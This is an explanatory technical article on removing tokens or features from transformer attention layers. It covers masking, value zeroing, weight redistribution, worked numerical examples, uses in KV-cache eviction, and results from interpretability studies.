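# Removing a token or feature from an attention layer: how attention weight is redistributed, how later computation changes, and how to attribute the effect

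## What an attention layer computes and what it means to remove an input

An attention layer carries information between the words of a text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. For each word it updates, the layer divides a fixed total of weight among the words it reads and adds up their contents in those proportions. To find out which words of a prompt a model's answer depended on, researchers often remove one word, run the model again and compare the two answers. With that word gone, the remaining words receive more weight, and every later layer works on inputs that did not occur in the original run. The difference between the answers is therefore hard to interpret, because it combines the loss of the word with changes elsewhere in the model.

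### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the token at each position into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the common design, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each block computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector.

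The running sum at one position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

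An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can do no better than statistics about which token tends to follow which. In a removal experiment, a token earlier in the prompt can therefore affect the prediction at the end only through attention in at least one layer.

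One more operation needs introducing, because it causes trouble later. Before each block, most modern models apply layer normalisation to the vector $z$:

$$\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Llama 2 and similar models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the size of each contribution after normalization depends on the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that if removing one contribution leaves the vector smaller, the division makes all the others larger.

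### Attention for one query

An attention layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different learned matrices. To update position $i$, a head multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ that it reads by two other matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query and the keys determine how much weight each position receives, and the values are the content that the head passes on.

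The attention score of token $j$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The scaling comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and it counteracts the tendency of dot products to grow with the length of the vectors. A function called the softmax then converts scores to attention weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

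$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad \sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=1,\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

In the middle equation, the softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the weights of one query in one head always sum to 1. For example, if a head reads three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score is then lowered, all three weights change, even though the second and third tokens have not. This happens because a token's weight depends on every token the head reads, while its score depends only on the query and its own key. Much of the confusion about removals comes from treating weights as if they behaved like scores.

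The sums stop at $j=i$ because of the causal mask. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position may not read from later ones, so the mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their exponentials zero. Removing the fifth token of a prompt therefore cannot alter anything at positions one to four. Masking a token in an experiment (also called attention knockout) works the same way. The experimenter sets one more score to minus infinity, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

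The last step is the output projection. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. A matrix $W_O$ maps the head's result $o_i$ back to the larger size, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Textbook presentations concatenate the results of all the heads and multiply once by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of $W_O$ and adding the outputs, so the heads of one layer do not interact within that layer. Masking a token in a single head therefore shifts that token's weight to other tokens in the same head and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged.

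### Removing a token and removing a feature

Removing a token means taking out one position so that other positions can no longer read from it. They lose access to everything stored in its vector, which can be more than the word itself. By the middle of the stack, the vector may also hold information that earlier attention layers copied from other positions, and Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens. However, if earlier layers have already copied the word's content to another position, masking the original position from layer 20 onward leaves that copy in place.

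A feature is something smaller. Researchers have no agreed definition, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, but they usually mean a property of the input that a person can recognise, such as "this is the name of a city" or "this sentence is negative". A common hypothesis holds that a model represents such a property as a direction in its vectors. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, removing the feature from a vector $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $u$:

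$$x' = x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the direction $u$ from a token's vector leaves the rest of the vector in place, and the token still receives a score and a weight. If the head's keys depend on $u$, the token's score changes, which shifts every other token's weight. Otherwise the weights stay the same and only the content differs. Removing a feature is therefore a narrower operation than removing a token, provided that the direction represents that feature and nothing else.

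### Three channels

Suppose that, given the prompt "The capital of France is", an attention head at the last position gives most of its weight to "France" and writes a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Paris". If an experimenter masks "France" in that head, the output can change through three channels.

When a token is removed, the effect most people have in mind is lost content. The token's term $a_{ij}v_j$ drops out of the head's sum, so the head no longer passes on information from "France". The size of the loss depends on both the weight $a_{ij}$ and the value vector $v_j$.

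Redistribution raises the weight of every remaining token, because the weights must again sum to 1. The head therefore passes on more of "capital" and "of" than it did in the original run, although their value vectors are unchanged. The increase is negligible if the removed token held little weight, but it can be very large if the token held nearly all of it.

The head's new output also changes later computation. It enters the residual stream, where it alters the normalisation, the MLP activations, and the queries, keys and values of later layers. Some of these changes add to the first effect of the removal. Others offset it, and researchers call this compensation or self-repair.

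The first two channels arise inside the attention layer where the removal takes place. If the experimenter masks "France" in every layer, they arise again in each one, acting on inputs that the earlier removals have already changed. The effects of the three channels therefore mix, and the final output does not show which channel produced which part of the change.

### Two questions about one difference

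*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a token's leave-one-out effect. The experimenter fixes a measurement, such as the log-probability the model assigns to a particular answer, and evaluates it with and without the token. The difference between the two values is the leave-one-out effect, a single number that captures the total change through all three channels.

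People often want to know instead how much the input contributed in the unmodified run. This can differ from the effect of removing it, as a toy case from Edin and colleagues shows. A head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their scalar values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and the first token contributes 0.5 of it. If the first token is masked, the second receives all the weight and the output is still 1, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. The usual reading of such tests, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, is that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, but this would miss the first token's contribution.

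Removing a token can also have a large effect when its value is 0. If the weights stay the same but the first token has the value 0 and the second has the value 1, the output is 0.5, all of it from the second token. Masking the first token doubles the output to 1. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much weight whatever their content, come close to this in real models. One could fairly say that the first token contributes by holding weight that would otherwise go to the second, so "contribution" is ambiguous until we specify whether holding weight counts.

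*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of removal experiments to the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. When two causes would each have been enough to produce an effect, both contribute to it in the standard usage reported by *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), although neither is necessary. The two tokens with value 1 are such a case. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) concludes that if the effect of removing one attention head depends on whether another is present, importance belongs to the combination and not to the individual head, a point that also applies to tokens.

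Which question matters depends on the purpose. Liaw and colleagues list several uses for leave-one-out effects, including finding text to cut from a prompt and giving credit to sources. For cutting text, the first question is the right one, because the user will run the model without the passage and wants to know what will happen, including the effects of redistribution. Credit is closer to the second question. If the model draws on two documents that state the same fact, each may have a leave-one-out effect near zero even though both contributed to the answer.

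The second question has no equally clean measurement. Attention weights come from the unmodified run and take almost no extra compute to obtain, but a weight leaves out the size and direction of the value vector it multiplies. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights to predict the effects of removing sources, but states that they miss effects from interactions between tokens.

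A better candidate uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the final normalisation factor is held at its value from the unmodified run, each logit is a sum of terms. Ferrando and colleagues give the term for one position read by one head as the attention weight times the dot product of the output-projected value vector and the predicted token's unembedding vector. This term measures what the head passes directly from that position to the logits. It misses any content that a later layer must process first, which may account for most of the effect of many tokens.

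McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two kinds of measurement for whole layers, rather than tokens, of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. For each layer they computed the direct effect, meaning the layer's contribution to the top-ranked token's logit with everything else held at its original state. Then they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt, let the rest of the model respond, and recorded the total effect. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because a removal ought to damage later layers as well. Except in the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly, largely because later layers offset the loss. A token-masking experiment would give different figures, but it raises the same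 question that McGrath and colleagues ask about their own result, which is whether the layer that had the effect in the intact model is responsible for it, or the parts that compensate once that layer is gone.

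## Calculating the immediate change in one attention head

Masking a token in a single layer changes only that layer's attention weights, while its queries, keys and values stay as they were in the original run. The head's new output can therefore be calculated exactly from the old weights and value vectors, without running the model again.

### Masking and value zeroing

Take one query in one head, so that we can drop the index $i$, and let $Z$ be the total of the exponentials $e^{s_k}$ over all the tokens the head reads. Each weight is $a_k=e^{s_k}/Z$. Masking token $j$ takes $e^{s_j}$ out of the total, which leaves $Z-e^{s_j}=Z(1-a_j)$. The other exponentials do not change, so each remaining weight becomes

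$$a_k'=\frac{e^{s_k}}{Z(1-a_j)}=\frac{a_k}{1-a_j}.$$

*CAOTE* (Goel, Park et al., 2025) proves this identity and bases a memory-saving method on it. Since every remaining weight grows by the same factor, the ratio between any two of them stays at $e^{s_k-s_l}$. The freed weight therefore goes mostly to the tokens that already had the most weight, regardless of how closely they resemble the removed token.

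Now let $m$ be the mean of the other tokens' values, weighted by their new weights:

$$m=\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{a_k}{1-a_j}\,v_k.$$

The original output is a mixture of the removed token and the rest, $o=a_jv_j+(1-a_j)m$. After masking, the output is just $m$. Subtracting one from the other gives the change:

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}}=m-o=a_j(m-v_j).$$

Suppose a head reads three tokens, A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 2, 1 and −1. The output is $1.2+0.3-0.1=1.4$. If we mask A, the weights of B and C become $0.3/0.4=0.75$ and $0.1/0.4=0.25$, still in the ratio of three to one, and the output falls by 0.9 to $0.75-0.25=0.5$. The formula gives the same change, since $m=0.5$ and $0.6\times(0.5-2)=-0.9$.

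Value zeroing keeps the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and sets A's value to zero. The output is then $0.3-0.1=0.2$. In general the change is

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}}=-a_jv_j,$$

and it differs from the change under masking by $a_jm$, which is 0.3 here. Writing the masking formula as $-a_jv_j+a_jm$ separates two of the three channels exactly. The term $-a_jv_j$ is the lost content, −1.2 in the example. The term $a_jm$ is the redistribution, which gives back 0.3 of it.

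The two methods can disagree about more than size, as the results for all three tokens show.

| Token | Weight | Value | Output if masked | Change | Output if value zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.57 | +0.17 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | 1.67 | +0.27 | 1.50 | +0.10 |

Token B adds 0.3 to the original output, so zeroing its value lowers the output by 0.3. Masking B raises the output, because B's value of 1 is below the mean of the other two, which is 1.57. The two methods could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether B pushes the output up or down. Both calculations are correct, but masking compares a token with the other tokens the head attends to, while value zeroing compares it with zero.

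Adding 10 to all three values makes the difference clearer. The output rises to 11.4. Masking A still lowers it by 0.9, because $m$ and $v_j$ both increase by 10, but zeroing A's value now lowers it by 7.2. The choice of removal method depends partly on whether zero is a sensible baseline in a real model.

### Changing one score part of the way

Some interventions lower a token's score without setting it to minus infinity. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, describe such a change as a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 inside the softmax. Multiplying a token's exponentiated score by $g$ is the same as adding $\ln g$ to the score, and masking is the limit as $g$ goes to zero. A gate outside the softmax multiplies the token's normalized weight and leaves the other weights unchanged. This is a partial form of value zeroing.

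If one score shifts by $\delta$, the total of the exponentials changes by the factor

$$r=1+a_j(e^{\delta}-1),$$

so the weights become

$$a_j'=\frac{a_je^{\delta}}{r},\qquad a_k'=\frac{a_k}{r}\quad(k\ne j).$$

The ratios among the other tokens' attention weights again stay the same, so the weighted mean of their value vectors is still $m$, and the output changes by $(a_j-a_j')(m-v_j)$. As $\delta \to -\infty$, $r$ approaches $1-a_j$ and the formula becomes the one for masking.

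Setting $\delta=-\ln 2$ halves A's exponential. Then $r=1-0.6\times0.5=0.7$, the weights are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the output is about 1.14. A's weight falls only from 0.6 to 0.43 because the sum of the exponentials also falls. Applying a gate of one half to A after the softmax would instead give weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7, and an output of 0.8.

The change of −0.26 is 29 per cent of the change under full masking. For a token with very little weight, halving the exponential would produce about half of the masking effect. For a token with a weight of 0.99, it would produce only about 1 per cent, because the weight falls only to 0.98. Extrapolating to full removal from a slight reduction in scores, or from a gradient, will therefore greatly underestimate the effect of tokens with high weights.

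In *Stop the Flip-Flop*, Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the partial formula to avoid computing attention twice in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions in parallel and then recheck some of them. To recheck a word fairly, the model has to predict it from its surroundings, but the stored key and value at that position would reveal it. They run attention once with the stored entries, then replace the key and value at the position being checked with those of a blank placeholder. This changes one score in that position's row, and they correct the whole row by dividing by $r$.

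Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights, because it multiplies each exponential and their total by the same factor. Gu and colleagues trained a small network to score stored tokens and added its scores to the attention scores of a frozen model. Trained to predict text, the network gave nearly the same score to every token, which left attention as it was. When they used those scores to decide which quarter of the tokens to keep, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, scored 4.33 on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, compared with 70.01 when it kept everything. Only differences between scores for the same query and head affect the weights, so a score of 5 may go with a large weight in one head and almost none in another.

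### Removing several tokens

Removing a phrase or a sentence means masking a set $J$ of tokens. *MomentKV* (2026) splits the output into two weighted means, one for the tokens that stay and one for those that go, which makes the derivation short. If $P$ is the total weight of the removed tokens, $\bar v_J$ their weighted mean value and $m_J$ the weighted mean of the rest, then the original output is $P\bar v_J+(1-P)m_J$. Masking leaves $m_J$, so the change is

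$$\Delta_J=P\,(m_J-\bar v_J)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}a_j(o-v_j)}{1-P}.$$

*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) derives the expression on the right. Each removed token adds one term to the numerator, but the denominator depends on the total weight removed, so the effect of removing several tokens is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Masking A alone changes the output by −0.90, and masking B alone changes it by +0.17, for a sum of −0.73. If we mask both, C gets all the weight and the output becomes −1. That is a change of −2.4, more than three times the sum of the separate changes.

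Removing the tokens one at a time gives the same total if we recalculate after the first removal. With A gone, B holds 0.75 of the weight and C is the only other token, so removing B changes the output by $0.75\times(-1-1)=-1.5$. B's effect has changed from slightly positive to strongly negative, although its value is the same, because A no longer dominates the mean we compare B to. With value zeroing, the separate effects add without recalculation, so zeroing A and B together changes the output by −1.5, the sum of −1.2 and −0.3.

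Ranking tokens by their single effects and removing the lowest few can therefore change the output more than removing a different set of the same size. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the set of a given size whose removal changes the output least is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also prove that the simple ranking comes within a constant factor of the best choice if the removed tokens hold little weight in total and the differences $o-v_j$ all point roughly the same way, so that the effects of separate removals cannot cancel.

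They checked the second condition on three models with texts of 128,000 tokens. It held for about 91 per cent of the combinations of layer, head and query position in Llama-3.1-8B and in a long-context version of Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it held for 76.5 per cent overall, but for fewer than 10 per cent in the first four layers. The guarantee is loose, with a typical factor above 10. The ranking did much better than that on small sets where they could try every combination, with a median error at most 1.16 times the best possible. These tests covered tokens with low attention weights, so they don't support adding up the effects of heavy tokens, which fails in the example above.

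### When the change is large

The change $a_j(m-v_j)$ is small if either factor is small. Removing a token with a weight of 0.01 moves the output by 1 per cent of the distance between the token's value and the mean of the rest. If the token's value is close to that mean, removing it changes the output little, whatever its weight. For Edin and colleagues' pair of tokens with equal weights and equal values, $m=v_j$ and the change is zero.

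Attention weights alone don't account for the second factor. In the example, masking C changes the output by 0.27, while masking B changes it by only 0.17, even though B has three times the weight. Choosing the token with the lowest weight as the safest to remove would therefore wrongly select C. Ranking by size of contribution, $|a_jv_j|$, also puts B and C in the wrong order, since it is 0.1 for C and 0.3 for B.

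The multiplier on the remaining weights, $1/(1-a_j)$, behaves quite differently at the two ends of its range. It is 1.11 when the removed token holds a weight of 0.1, 2 at 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Goel and colleagues write the size of the change in a form that contains this multiplier:

$$\|\Delta_{\text{mask}}\|=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,\|o-v_j\|.$$

The change never exceeds the distance between $v_j$ and $m$, even though the multiplier grows without limit as $a_j$ approaches 1. The original output approaches $v_j$ at the same time, so $\|o-v_j\|$ shrinks as fast as the multiplier grows. But if the removed token had a weight of 0.99, the tokens that supplied 1 per cent of the mixture now supply all of it, and small differences among their weights, which barely affected the original output, determine the new one.

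Rounding errors also cause trouble when $a_j$ is close to 1, because the formula then divides one very small number by another. *PeekKV* (2026) keeps the denominator at or above one millionth. Recomputing the softmax over the remaining scores and calculating $m$ directly is safer. Masking has no defined result if no other token is left, as when the first position of a text attends only to itself. When the masked token comes before the current position, *PeekKV* notes that the current position always keeps some weight, so $a_j$ is below 1 in exact arithmetic.

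### Tests in cache eviction

The main practical use of these formulas is to save memory. As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every token. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Zhang and colleagues put the cache at about 48 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, compared with about 7 gigabytes for the model's weights. Eviction methods delete the entries that seem least useful. For every later query, deleting an entry has the same effect as masking it, but positions that attended to the token before its eviction keep whatever they copied from it.

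Older eviction methods rank tokens by the attention they receive. Goel and colleagues rank them by how much removing each one changes the head's output, and evict the one whose removal changes it least. They added this score to three existing methods and tested four Llama and Qwen models on predicting book text, finding a fact hidden in a long document, and 16 tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests.

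With Llama 3.1-8B and a cache of about 2,000 tokens, the new score raised the LongBench average of the H2O method from 16.9 to 33.3, while the model with its full cache scored 49.2. It raised TOVA's average from 37.5 to 38.2 and SnapKV's from 39.6 to 40.1. H2O's large gain is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears to be, because H2O ranks tokens by attention accumulated over many queries. The formula's inputs are then no longer the weights of any one query, so its result is not an exact error. TOVA uses the last query's actual weights, which is the case the proof covers, and it gained less than one point.

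Results from an approximate version of the score support the same conclusion. This version replaces the head's output with the plain average of all the values, and it matched or beat the exact version in several of these tests, reaching 34.1 with H2O and 40.7 with SnapKV. The method did not always improve accuracy, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract. In the hidden-fact test with Llama 3.2-3B and the smallest cache, it lowered TOVA's accuracy from 0.172 to 0.150.

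Goel and colleagues evict up to 128 tokens at once, but their score assumes that only one is removed. They expected the score to work better with smaller batches, but the results are mixed. On one question-answering task, H2O with the new score did worse with batches of 32 (32.4) than with batches of 128 (40.3). Batch size also affects when tokens are evicted, so this comparison does not isolate the error caused by treating joint removals as separate.

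*LongFlow* (2026) simplifies the formula by assuming that the softmax total stays the same after an eviction. The change then reduces to the evicted token's own contribution, $a_jv_j$. This is the value-zeroing formula, which omits the redistribution term $a_jm$. In the three-token example, the shortcut would evict C, although evicting B changes the output less. The shortcut is reasonable when $a_jm$ is small compared with the differences between tokens. A low $a_j$ alone does not ensure this, because it shrinks both terms of the exact formula equally.

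Zhang and colleagues keep the exact single-token error and sum its square over the last eight queries of the prompt. On RULER, with texts of 128,000 tokens and 5 per cent of the cache left, their method averaged 82.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.7 for the best competing method and 84.8 for the full cache. Its lead over the best competing method was about four points on the other two models, but on LongBench it was below one point for all three.

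The choice of queries may matter more than the choice of formula. A token's weight depends on the query attending to it, and an eviction method has to act before the answer's queries exist. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) has the model write a short trial continuation and calculates the removal error for the queries that arise in it. With a cache of 128 entries, this raised the LongBench average from 35.9, using the prompt's own queries, to 39.8, and further trial continuations raised it to 40.3. In the paper's breakdown of the gains, the error formula itself was only a minor refinement. Similarly, a removal effect calculated at the last position of a prompt applies only to that position, because another query in the same head can give the same token a very different weight.

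### What the formula leaves out

The calculation gives the change in one head's output, expressed in that head's own low-dimensional space. Two changes of equal length in that space can have very different effects on the residual stream, because the output projection $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Bilal and colleagues therefore multiply the change by the head's block of $W_O$ before measuring it. The heads of a layer do not interact within that layer, so the change in the layer's attention output is exactly the sum of these projected changes.

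If an experimenter masks a token in every layer, weights and values saved from the original run give the correct change only in the first layer, because the inputs to later layers have already changed. The formula still holds in those layers, but applying it requires the new weights and values, which means running the model. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explored a compromise in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*: they recalculate the attention output of a single block and pass it through a shallow network, essentially one MLP and the unembedding, to estimate the change in the logits.

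A large immediate change need not produce a large final one. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared masking the marker token at the start of the input with zeroing its value in π0.5, a robot-control model. Masking disturbed the robot's planned actions much less than zeroing did, with mean deviations of 0.051 and 0.238 respectively over 15 starting situations. One possible explanation was that redistribution replaces the marker's contribution, so that $a_jm$ and $a_jv_j$ are nearly equal and cancel inside the attention layer.

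They tested this by calculating both terms with the original queries, keys and values, after the output projection, and found that the terms did not cancel. The immediate change averaged 5.67 under masking and 2.96 under value zeroing, although masking had the smaller effect on the robot's actions. To avoid unstable divisions, they left out queries that gave the marker more than 0.9999 of the weight in any head. This removed about half of the queries in the layer where the marker receives the most attention, so the averages are weak evidence about the most extreme cases. The calculation also does not explain the reversal, which must arise in the later layers or in the repeated passes that refine the model's actions.

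## Choosing how to remove a token

Masking and value zeroing both act inside an attention layer. An experimenter can also delete the token from the text or replace it with something else. These methods block different paths through which the token can affect the output, so two of them can give different results for the same token even when both runs are correct.

### Five methods

Deletion takes the token out of the text and runs the whole model again. The removal can affect the output through all three channels, and every later token shifts one position earlier. Testing every source in a prompt this way takes one run per source plus one for the full text, according to *AttriBoT* (2024), which describes ways to speed up such tests. The keys and values before the deleted text stay the same, so the experimenter can reuse them.

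Masking a token in all layers stops every query in every head from attending to it. Liaw and colleagues show that the remaining tokens then have the same vectors at every layer as if the token had been deleted and the others had kept their old position numbers. The vectors match because attention is the only operation that moves information between positions.

Masking a token in only a few layers, or for only a few queries, blocks some of the routes its content can take to the output. This can be used to locate a route, but the content may still reach the output along another one.

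Value zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged in the layer where it is applied. But it changes that layer's output, which changes the queries and keys in later layers, so the attention weights there change too unless the experimenter freezes them at their values from the unmodified run.

Replacing a token means putting another word, an average vector or an activation from a different prompt in its position. That position still receives attention weight. If the new content has a different key, the position's score changes, and the other tokens' weights rise or fall so that the total stays at one.

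For one query in one head, the effects of value zeroing, masking and replacement with a dataset average differ only in the baseline, a vector $r$ that replaces the token's value. If the attention weights stay fixed, this replacement changes the output by $a_j(r-v_j)$. Value zeroing sets $r=0$, and the third method sets $r$ to the average value over a dataset. Masking gives the same output as setting $r=m$, the weighted mean of the other tokens' values. For token A in the earlier example, the output changes by −1.2 with value zeroing, −0.9 with masking and −0.6 with replacement by an average value of 1.

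| Method | Channels open | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All three, plus a shift in positions | What would the model do with the shorter text? | Mixes the loss of the token with the shift; can leave ungrammatical text |
| Masking in all layers | All three | What would the model do if nothing could read this token? | Heads that relied on the token produce unusual mixtures |
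| Masking in a few layers or for a few queries | All three, but only along the masked routes | Does this position need to read the token in these layers? | Copies and other routes hide the token's importance |
| Value zeroing | Lost content and later computation; redistribution only in later layers | How much does the token's value supply at the observed weights? | Zero may be an unusual value; the head's output may shrink |
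| Replacement | Lost content and later computation; redistribution if the key changes | What difference does this content make compared with that content? | The result depends on the substitute, which brings content of its own |

### Gates and rescaling

Code for removing attention often multiplies the weights by a gate after the softmax, and the effect it measures depends on whether it then renormalizes them. Setting one weight to zero without changing the others drops the term $a_jv_j$, which is exactly value zeroing for that query. If the code then divides the remaining weights by their sum, the result is the same as masking the token before the softmax.

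The same holds for a partial gate $g$. If the code rescales the weights after applying the gate, the result is the same as adding $\ln g$ to the score. Without rescaling, the result is partial value zeroing. Liaw and colleagues use a rescaled gate to remove text gradually. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) also use one in *Mask2Cause*, a forecasting model that learns which time series may use information from which others. They add the logarithm of the gate to the attention score, with a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, so even a closed gate leaves a little attention weight.

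Zeroing a token's entry in the key-value cache still leaves the token with some attention weight, because a key of zero gives a score of zero rather than minus infinity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this method and describes it as masking, although masking is a different operation. If a head reads three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, zeroing the first token's entry reduces its weight from 0.67 to 0.21. If the other scores are strongly negative, the zeroed entry can receive most of the weight.

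Adding up the weights of the remaining tokens shows which operation the code performed. They sum to 1 after masking and to $1-a_j$ after value zeroing. In the example with the blank cache entry, they sum to 0.79.

### Three early studies

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether a large attention weight means that an item matters to the decision. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. Most of the models used an encoder to mix information between neighbouring words, then an attention layer to combine the results into one vector for a linear classifier. Serrano and Smith set an item's weight in the attention layer to zero and rescaled the others so that they summed to one, which is equivalent to masking that item for a single query.

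In the models that attended over sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention weight changed the decision in 8 to 12 per cent of the test texts, depending on the dataset, when removing a random sentence did not. In 84 to 90 per cent, neither removal changed the decision. When items were instead removed in ranked order until the decision changed, ranking them by gradient required fewer removals than ranking them by weight for over half of the test texts in 10 of the 16 models with encoders.

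Only a linear classifier follows the attention layer in this design, so very little later computation can confuse the result. The experiment shows that attention weight poorly predicts the effect of removal in these models. It can't show that the original words were unimportant, because the encoder had already mixed information from different words. Serrano and Smith also suggest that the evidence for a topic may be spread over several sentences. Similarly, Naim and Asher (2024) observe in *On explaining with attention matrices* that a film review may contain several passages that would each justify the label.

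*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also objected that text classification is a poor test case. Classifiers with uniform attention weights performed about as well as those with learned weights, so the classification findings may not carry over to tasks such as translation.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing to measure how much each token contributes to another token's vector in one layer. They set one token's value vector to zero in every head and computed the rest of the layer as usual, including the MLP. The score is the cosine distance, a measure of the angle between two vectors, between the other token's original and new outputs. They did not remove the token from the layer's input because doing so would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights under study.

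The evaluation used half of a set of 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. Each sentence had a hidden word whose form depended on a known cue, as when "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". In BERT, a model that processes text in both directions, value zeroing identified the cues better than the other scores tested, and raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

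A simple classifier tended to distinguish singular from plural best in layers where value zeroing gave the cue a high score. The rank correlation was 0.65 for the original model and 0.64 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for attention weights. Value zeroing scores agreed much less with effects on the model's answer. Mohebbi and colleagues combined the scores across layers and compared them with the drop in the correct word's probability after blanking out each input word. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.31, the highest of any method they tested, but too low to use one measurement in place of the other.

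Value zeroing can therefore compare contributions within a layer using the attention weights the model computed. The cosine distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the prediction, and a large change in one layer may not matter to the output. Blanking out words is a form of replacement, so it isn't a true standard either, and Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that none exists.

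Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used masking to trace how a model completes a sentence like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 queries that it had completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the layers.

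Masking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the predicted word's probability by up to 60 per cent. Masking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that the last position takes in the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later. This supports a claim about where the last position needs access to these words but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

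The percentages also don't measure how much each word contributed. Wider windows of layers gave larger drops, and masking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect. Blocking the first word of the text, whatever it was, also lowered the probability substantially. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, the largest drop for the subject fell from 60 to 40 per cent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop for the relation fell from about 20 per cent to under 5. The two peaks stayed in the same order, but much of their original size had not come from the words under study.

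Geva and colleagues say value zeroing has effectively the same blocking effect as masking. Both methods do remove the token's content, but only masking redistributes its attention weight to the other tokens.

### Shifted positions

Deleting a token also changes the position information that transformers use. Many current models encode the distance between tokens. In these models, deleting one token shortens the distance between every earlier token and every later token by one, but leaves distances within the later text unchanged.

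*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example from a text classifier. The attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting "is" from between them raised the weight to 0.12, but replacing "is" with the placeholder for an unknown word raised it only to 0.08. The paper attributes the difference to the words' positions. However, deletion also frees the weight on "is" for the remaining tokens, while the placeholder receives weight of its own, so the difference also includes redistribution.

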